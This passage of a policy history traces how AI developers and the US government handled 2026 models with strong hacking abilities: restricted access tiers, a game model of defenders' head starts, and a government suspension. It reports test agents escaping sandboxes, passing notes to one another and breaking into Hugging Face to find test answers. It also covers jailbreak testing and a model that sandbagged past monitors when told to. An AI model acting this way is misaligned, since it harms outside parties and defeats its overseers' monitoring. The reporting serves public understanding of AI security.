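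The exploits were still real, and a precaution can be sensible even if the company profits from it. Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview was much stronger than OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, because Anthropic had counted working exploits while OpenAI feared a use of its model that it had not observed. A government institute soon confirmed much of Anthropic's account.

### OpenAI checks the user

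OpenAI took a different approach. In February 2026 it had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and on 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) did not mention Anthropic, but it denied that it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria and automatic checks instead. Willison (2026) describes the basic check, in which the user sends a photograph of a government identity document and a company called Persona processes it.

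By May OpenAI had three levels of access, which its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with an example. Someone asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that looks for outdated software. For an approved defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. If the defender then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 still refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, runs it.

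OpenAI limited that version to specialists such as testers whom companies hire to attack their systems. OpenAI meant it to refuse fewer requests than the public model, not to be much more capable. OpenAI monitored its use, and from 1 June required individual users to protect their accounts against phishing, since a criminal who stole an approved account would have the same access as its owner.

An identity document shows who a person is but little about what they intend, so OpenAI relied more on watching users after admitting them, while Anthropic relied on picking partners it already had reason to trust. OpenAI's method admits more honest small defenders and probably more dishonest applicants. It was easier to justify for a model whose standard version was already on sale, because an impostor gained only the removal of some refusals. In October, Anthropic moved in the same direction, replacing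 Project Glasswing's hand-picked access with a three-tier programme that security teams could apply to.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and to the organisations in Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, and Anthropic charged 60% less for them than for Mythos Preview: $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output.

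Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ in their safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by distillation. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely between users because Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. A biologist could lose Fable 5 for much of a day's work, while a lawyer might never notice the safeguards. Mythos 5 came without the restrictions on hacking, and Anthropic planned to give a few biologists a version without the restrictions on biology.

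Shevlane's structured access depended on separating good uses of a model from bad ones without making the model worse. The split came close to this, and was possible only because Anthropic had not released the weights.

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of Mythos-level models, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. Yet only a week later it called its safeguards robust enough for general release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from withholding such a model to releasing one in less than three months. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails.

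Anthropic gave evidence for this confidence. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, using 30 publicly known tricks, and the model complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic with these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This plan suits a hosted model because the developer can repair a broken safeguard within hours, though a skilled attacker might do a lot of harm in that time.

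### A model of the defenders' head start

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, published in July 2026, Landolt and colleagues treated the question of how long defenders should have a model to themselves as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by choosing a window, *W*, the number of weekly rounds for which it keeps its new model from the attacker.

If *W* is 0, the laboratory makes a public release and both sides get the model immediately. If *W* is between 1 and 48, it makes a pre-release, in which the defender gets the model immediately and the attacker gets it *W* rounds later. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model.

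The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaws. In each round, each side attempts one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model. The attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit. The defender must find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it to users. Shipping takes one round and always succeeds.

| Chance of success per round | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
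|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* rounds on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 rounds, to be ready. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2, to ship a patch. An attacker with only Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7.

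| Laboratory's choice | Attacker ready | Patch shipped | First on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release: both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 rounds |
| Embargo: both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 |
| Pre-release: only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 |

The attacker's lead doubles when both sides get the better model. Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits, where the chance of success nearly doubled, and the defender has more steps to complete than the attacker. Landolt and colleagues found the same pattern across five successive models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. When both sides always had the latest model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's losses hardly changed.

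Even when a patch ships first, users remain at risk until they install it. In the game, installation takes nine rounds, with another ninth of users protected in each. The nine rounds are based on an industry average of 63 days to repair a known flaw. During that time, the attacker can keep attacking users who have not installed the patch, and can study the patch to work out what the flaw was.

By a rough calculation, the head start prevents more than half of the harm, assuming that both sides take exactly their average time and ignoring attacks that start from the patch. After a public release, all users are exposed for the 3.1 rounds before the patch ships, and on average half of them are exposed for the nine rounds after it. That is as harmful as exposing all users for 7.6 rounds. With a pre-release, the attacker is ready only after some users have installed the patch, and the total falls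 to about 3.1 rounds.

The full game includes chance and lets both sides plan ahead. With two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is a window of 24 rounds, or 168 days. This reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under a public release to 0.27. The defender gains 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from one round of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. Landolt and colleagues count each round of delay as a loss of 0.05 units, so 24 rounds add up to a loss of 1.2 units, well below the gain.

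They also varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each new model, to see whether the conclusion depended on their exact values. A pre-release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of these draws, and most often for Mythos Preview. These calculations used a single flaw, for which the best window was about 12 rounds, so they are much stronger evidence for a head start than for the figure of 168 days.

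### How far to trust the 168 days

The success rates are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues had five copies of the language model GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test scores, with each copy playing a different kind of security expert. The random variation reflects how much the five copies disagreed, so it would not account for an error they all made.

Such an error could change who wins the race. If an attacker with Opus 4.6 built exploits at a rate of 0.20 instead of 0.14, the attacker would be ready after 9.5 rounds, usually before a defender with Mythos Preview. A pre-release would still be better than a public release. Anthropic's Firefox experiment suggests an error in the other direction, since Opus 4.6 almost never built a working exploit there. In that case, the head start would protect people more than it does in the game.

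The cost of delay is an assumption too. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and picked one for which the best choice fell between immediate release and the longest possible wait. A higher value gives a shorter window. It also has to cover everything other users lose while they wait, which for a general-purpose model includes a lot of work unrelated to security.

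The game has only one laboratory. If a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards in week 10, the defenders' head start would end that week, whatever the first laboratory had chosen. It would also end if attackers got into the restricted model, as outsiders reportedly did with Mythos Preview. The game also has at most three flaws, whereas the real defenders had thousands and too few people to patch them. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best window, which suggests that real defenders need longer, but the game is too small to show how much longer.

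Its results depended most on how quickly defenders could write and test patches. Help with patching might therefore help an overloaded volunteer more than extra weeks of secrecy would. Anthropic reached a similar view from experience, and said in June it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

Fable 5 came out 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. That is nine rounds in the game, no longer than its users take to install a single patch. The game's recommended window is 24 rounds, or 168 days. That window would have ended on 22 September, so on this comparison Anthropic released Fable 5 far too early.

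But in the game, a public release gives attackers the new model's full abilities, and Fable 5 was supposed to keep its hacking skills from them. As long as the classifiers worked, attackers who used it for hacking got help only from Opus 4.8, while vetted defenders still had the better model, Mythos 5. In the game's terms, the window stayed open after 9 June and would close when somebody broke the safeguards or another developer released an equal model without them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Landolt and colleagues left safeguards out of their game as a subject for later work, so the game can't be used to estimate how much of the missing 105 days the classifiers replaced.

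Defenders also did not all get the same head start. Many of the first partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April. The power, water and healthcare organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had it for at most seven days before Fable 5 went on sale. If the safeguards had failed in the first week, most of these organisations would have had no time to ship a patch.

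## June and July 2026: the US government enters release decisions

Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing after consulting US security agencies, and it set Fable 5's sale date. In June 2026 the government began taking part in such decisions. It first offered companies a voluntary review, and ten days later ordered Anthropic to cut off many of its users.

### The executive order of 2 June

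President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a week before Fable 5 came out. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The tests include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers that take part in the framework can ask whether a model they are still building will be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early.

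The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order does not limit how long the partners then have exclusive access to the model. This arrangement is much like Project Glasswing, with a government test at the start and officials helping to choose the partners. The threshold concerns only hacking, so the order does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is bad at hacking.

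Other parts of the order deal with problems that Project Glasswing had exposed. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to check reports of flaws and decide which patches were most urgent. He also told the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section on advanced models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. The clause leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

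### Why the administration moved

Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July promoted open models. Mythos Preview changed the discussion in Washington. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fortune (2026) described a wider shift towards treating advanced AI as a matter of cyberwarfare and infrastructure security.

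The White House was divided. According to Tech Policy Press, Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw a national security emergency. On the other side, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, worried that voluntary reviews would one day become mandatory, even after officials had rewritten the draft to rule out licensing.

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. It asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, according to Particle.news' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns*. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the hours before the ceremony, as Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports, and he called off the signing. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's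 *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). OpenAI reportedly supported the order.

The version he signed twelve days later allowed 30 days. This may shorten the public's wait by less than it seems, because the 30 days end when the partners get the model. If the partners then had it for 60 days, the public would still wait 90.

### Nine hours on 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way around its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended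 Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no details. The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

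Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Both were offline by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call and less than five hours after the letter. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, Lutnick's letter would have had almost no effect on the copies people had downloaded.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The reported technique was largely to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security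 executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the questions were ones defenders would normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

This is an argument from marginal risk, and it is a good one for this single finding. Anthropic ran the comparison and had a great deal of money at stake, but other people can test the models it named. A government might still worry that someone who can get past a safeguard once will do so again for something worse. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique had got only into this margin.

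Officials gave several reasons. One told Axios that models at the level of Mythos had to go through the administration so that it could strengthen the government's defences first. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reports. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said none had to.

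Amazon's finding does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The technique got around Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards and only vetted partners could use it. The choice of partners may explain the order better. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was reportedly pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. If the partners were the main concern, the government could have asked Anthropic to remove particular ones. It had already done so once, and a source close to the company said Anthropic had complied quickly.

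Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security points out. Four members of Congress, two of them Republicans, asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what standard he had applied and whether the department had tested other companies' models against it. They also asked for the facts behind any finding of a military-intelligence risk, a finding that the rule he apparently used requires.

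Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written those powers with publicly available AI services in mind. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls deal with things that cross a border, while a hosted model's weights stay on American servers and only its answers are sent abroad. Open-weight models have so far not faced such controls, partly because nobody can contain them after publication. The government therefore used its strongest power against hosted models, the form of release that was already easiest to correct.

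Acting quickly on thin evidence can be right when the action is reversible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day offline does users 1 unit of harm and that a serious flaw in the safeguards would do 20 units a day. An official who thinks there is a 10% chance that the flaw is serious should suspend the model, because the expected harm from leaving it online is 2 units a day. If tests then show that older models give the same help, and the estimate falls to 2%, the expected harm falls to 0.4 units a day and the official should restore the model. On the public evidence, a suspension of a few days was defensible, but Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks.

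### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The two sides reached an impasse by Tuesday and then began negotiating a wider agreement about future releases.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale to everyone | With Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Not released |
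| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Back for listed US organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Return to other partners under discussion | Limited preview continues |
| 9 July | On sale | Vetted access | On sale to everyone |

On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American companies and federal agencies. The list included more than 100 organisations, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he kept the right to change the terms again. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future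 releases, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it refuses harmless programming requests more often too. Blocked requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had found the same flaws, so by Anthropic's own account the classifier probably made little difference to what an attacker could get. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones had justified a shutdown.

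The lasting result may be a common way to judge such findings, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would apparently score low on added ability and range of attacks, and perhaps high on ease of use, since it took little more than a plain request. One weakness is that added ability is measured against existing tools, so each stronger model on the market makes the next jailbreak look less serious.

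Users suffered much of the harm from the suspension. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that security companies lost a tool they had begun to rely on. The foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longest for Mythos 5. Withdrawing Mythos 5 from vetted defenders took away the head start that Landolt and colleagues had favoured, and could have improved overall security only if some of the partners were a danger.

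### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request before a launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to release the model in stages but not to need approval for each customer. About 20 companies got access on 26 June.

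OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below its Critical threshold. OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a wide release but objected to making them permanent, because they kept "the best tools" from users and cyber defenders. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions, and the model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

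This was close to the policy Guerreiro and colleagues had recommended, in which a regulator requires a limited trial before deciding on wide release. Their case depends on the regulator learning something from the trial. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published what officials learned in those 13 days.

It is also unclear how voluntary the limits were. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that OpenAI had received clearance, because "no such permission is required or granted", and said that companies alone decide when to release. But less than four weeks before, the same administration had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best models. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

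### Who should decide

The White House's formal position leaves release decisions to developers, who know their models best and can act fastest. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals ignore export rules. He wants the government to strengthen its defences instead. But developers profit from release, and in June Anthropic refused a request to pause because it thought the request was mistaken. Anthropic was probably right about the evidence, but a developer that was wrong could have refused in the same way, so a purely voluntary scheme offers no protection when it is most needed.

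Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing. On the night the government stopped Anthropic's product, the company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic might gain from mandatory testing, since a large company can afford tests that a small competitor cannot.

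That is much of Sacks's objection to what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for their queues. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it promoted fear to get rules that suited it. He predicted that voluntary review would become compulsory, and within ten days of the order it did, though through a different law. The bar on licensing that he wanted did not prevent this. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, argued that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. They also quote critics who warn that a company facing an unfavourable decision has no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. A licensing law could be slow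 and could favour large firms, but it would at least give a refused company something to challenge in court.

An October 2026 proposal would have regulators, instead of developers, run the tiers of access. Özcan and colleagues had already wanted government institutes to set the thresholds for each tier, and under this plan officials would also decide who gets access. This change would remove one conflict of interest, since several of Anthropic's first partners were also its investors, and would let a hospital apply once instead of separately to every company.

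The events of June tested the idea on a small scale, with mixed results. Officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers and reopened Mythos 5 to a chosen list, so they could evidently handle about a hundred organisations. But they favoured American organisations and published no criteria. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals need such tools, and a regulator reviewing 100 applications a week would take almost 40 years to get through 200,000. It would have to rely on automatic checks, as OpenAI does, and reserve individual review for the most dangerous abilities.

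### The voluntary scheme since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. It did not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

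Most leading developers take part in government testing. In June, Meta was the main exception, and *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) describes the White House pressing it to join. The public now learns less about the results. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models.

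The government has reason to keep the tests secret, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass or fail it. But it could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it without revealing anything about a model's abilities. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allied governments are also left uncertain about the framework, although their companies were among those that lost access in June. Without a public count of the models that officials have tested, delayed or passed, nobody outside the scheme can tell whether it has prevented any harm or how much delay it has caused.

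## July to December 2026: a security incident, strong Chinese open models and a divided industry

The White House framework gives officials access to a model before its first outside users. In July 2026, while officials were still writing the framework, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the American site where developers publish open models. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. A dispute over Chinese open models reached a critical point in the same weeks.

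### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Its test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Each copy of a model, called an agent, worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. All the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software. Agents used it to leave notes for one another, then exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet.

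The agents were looking for the answers to the test. They found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and between 10 and 12 July they worked their way into the company's main systems. Most of the agents already had the right answers by then, but they assumed that the grader would also check how they had got them. The grader did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents withdrew when they came across what the others were doing.

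OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the shared service in early July did not know what this meant. Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later. *As the AI industry calls for help to "pace" AI development* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services. Asked whether there might be more victims, Sam Altman said there could be.

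The agents ran without most of the safeguards on OpenAI's public models, because the test was meant to show the agents' full ability. OpenAI reports that its normal ChatGPT set-up can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. It also reports that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since the company improved its monitor with the incident in mind. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests.

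The incident showed that a model can put outsiders at risk even while it is kept inside the company, which had looked like the one safe choice. In the earlier two-period example, a dangerous model does 50 units of damage per period if it is open and none if it is hosted. If it also did some damage while the developer kept control of it, waiting would still be better than opening immediately unless that damage exceeded about 19 units per period. The incident is therefore a reason to contain models better during testing rather than to release them sooner. It also shows that rules which apply only at release can come too late.

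In defending itself, Hugging Face had to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff first gave the records to leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on their own machines. This took hours instead of the usual days and kept the stolen passwords inside the company. As Sherman (2026) observed in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an American model had attacked an American company, which then used a Chinese model to help defend itself. Willison thought the episode made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security.

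Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but it published this account before anyone knew whose model had attacked it. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". An approved account with fewer refusals, like those OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, might have solved the first problem if Hugging Face had already had one. Hugging Face would still have had to send the attack data to an outside firm.

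### What OpenAI paused, and Altman's change of view

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then let each kind of work resume as it met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about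 it is false.

Altman had been one of the industry's leading advocates of speed. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) reports that he now told a podcast this was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could strengthen its defences. On 29 July he told reporters that he had talked to the White House about the need to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August he went further in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi. He said "I think it is a good time to slow down" and that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not behave as their developers intended.

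When Altman changed his position on open weights in January 2025, he cited no new evidence about safety. This time he had some, and OpenAI made real sacrifices to act on it. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, also quoted by thezvi, was less impressed, arguing that no company wants to train models that break out of their containers and expose it to lawsuits. Saxe's explanation is plausible and would make the pause easier to believe, but if he is right, the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that threatened only other people.

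Altman added that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. His change of view was therefore mainly about the pace of research, and OpenAI still released its most capable model a few weeks later.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. An official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House of the delay to Astra's release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*,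 2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

By 1 September the company no longer had much doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of building exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it also built an attack that started from a web page and could run commands on the computer running the browser. In June, OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical partly because it had not produced a complete attack of this kind.

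OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. This kept the promise only if the rules were already adequate, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with other approved defenders to get access later. Anthropic had divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way. OpenAI accepted that its limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful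 cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against the model acting harmfully on its own. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten different tricks would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore needs its other defences, such as separate filters and checks on suspicious accounts, to catch people who keep trying.

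The evidence about Astra's behaviour was mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to break into the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. Because the testers gave it instructions, these results do not show that Astra hides anything in normal use. They do make its clean record weaker evidence than the same record from a model that was easier to monitor.

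The case for releasing Astra was that it stayed on OpenAI's servers, where the company could tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, and that rivals would soon have similar models anyway. The case against was that four weeks was too little time to check new defences for the first model at the highest level of risk. OpenAI was still willing to change its plans. On 29 September, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had pulled the release of GPT-6.1. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) covers the November launch of a version of Astra for research on software flaws.

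### Kimi K3 and the letters of July

None of these controls would work on a model that people can download, and the downloadable models were improving quickly. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had designed a chip for running a very small model built like itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, points out that open models had broken out of sandboxes too. By late July, some American officials reportedly wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open models. The industry responded with three public statements within five days.

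| Date | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 25 organisations at first, 235 by 2 August | No premature restrictions on open models |
| 27 July | Dario Amodei, for Anthropic | Safety tests for all highly capable models; action on chip sales and distillation |
| 28 July | 1,224 employees of AI companies at first, 1,324 by 2 August | International tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary |

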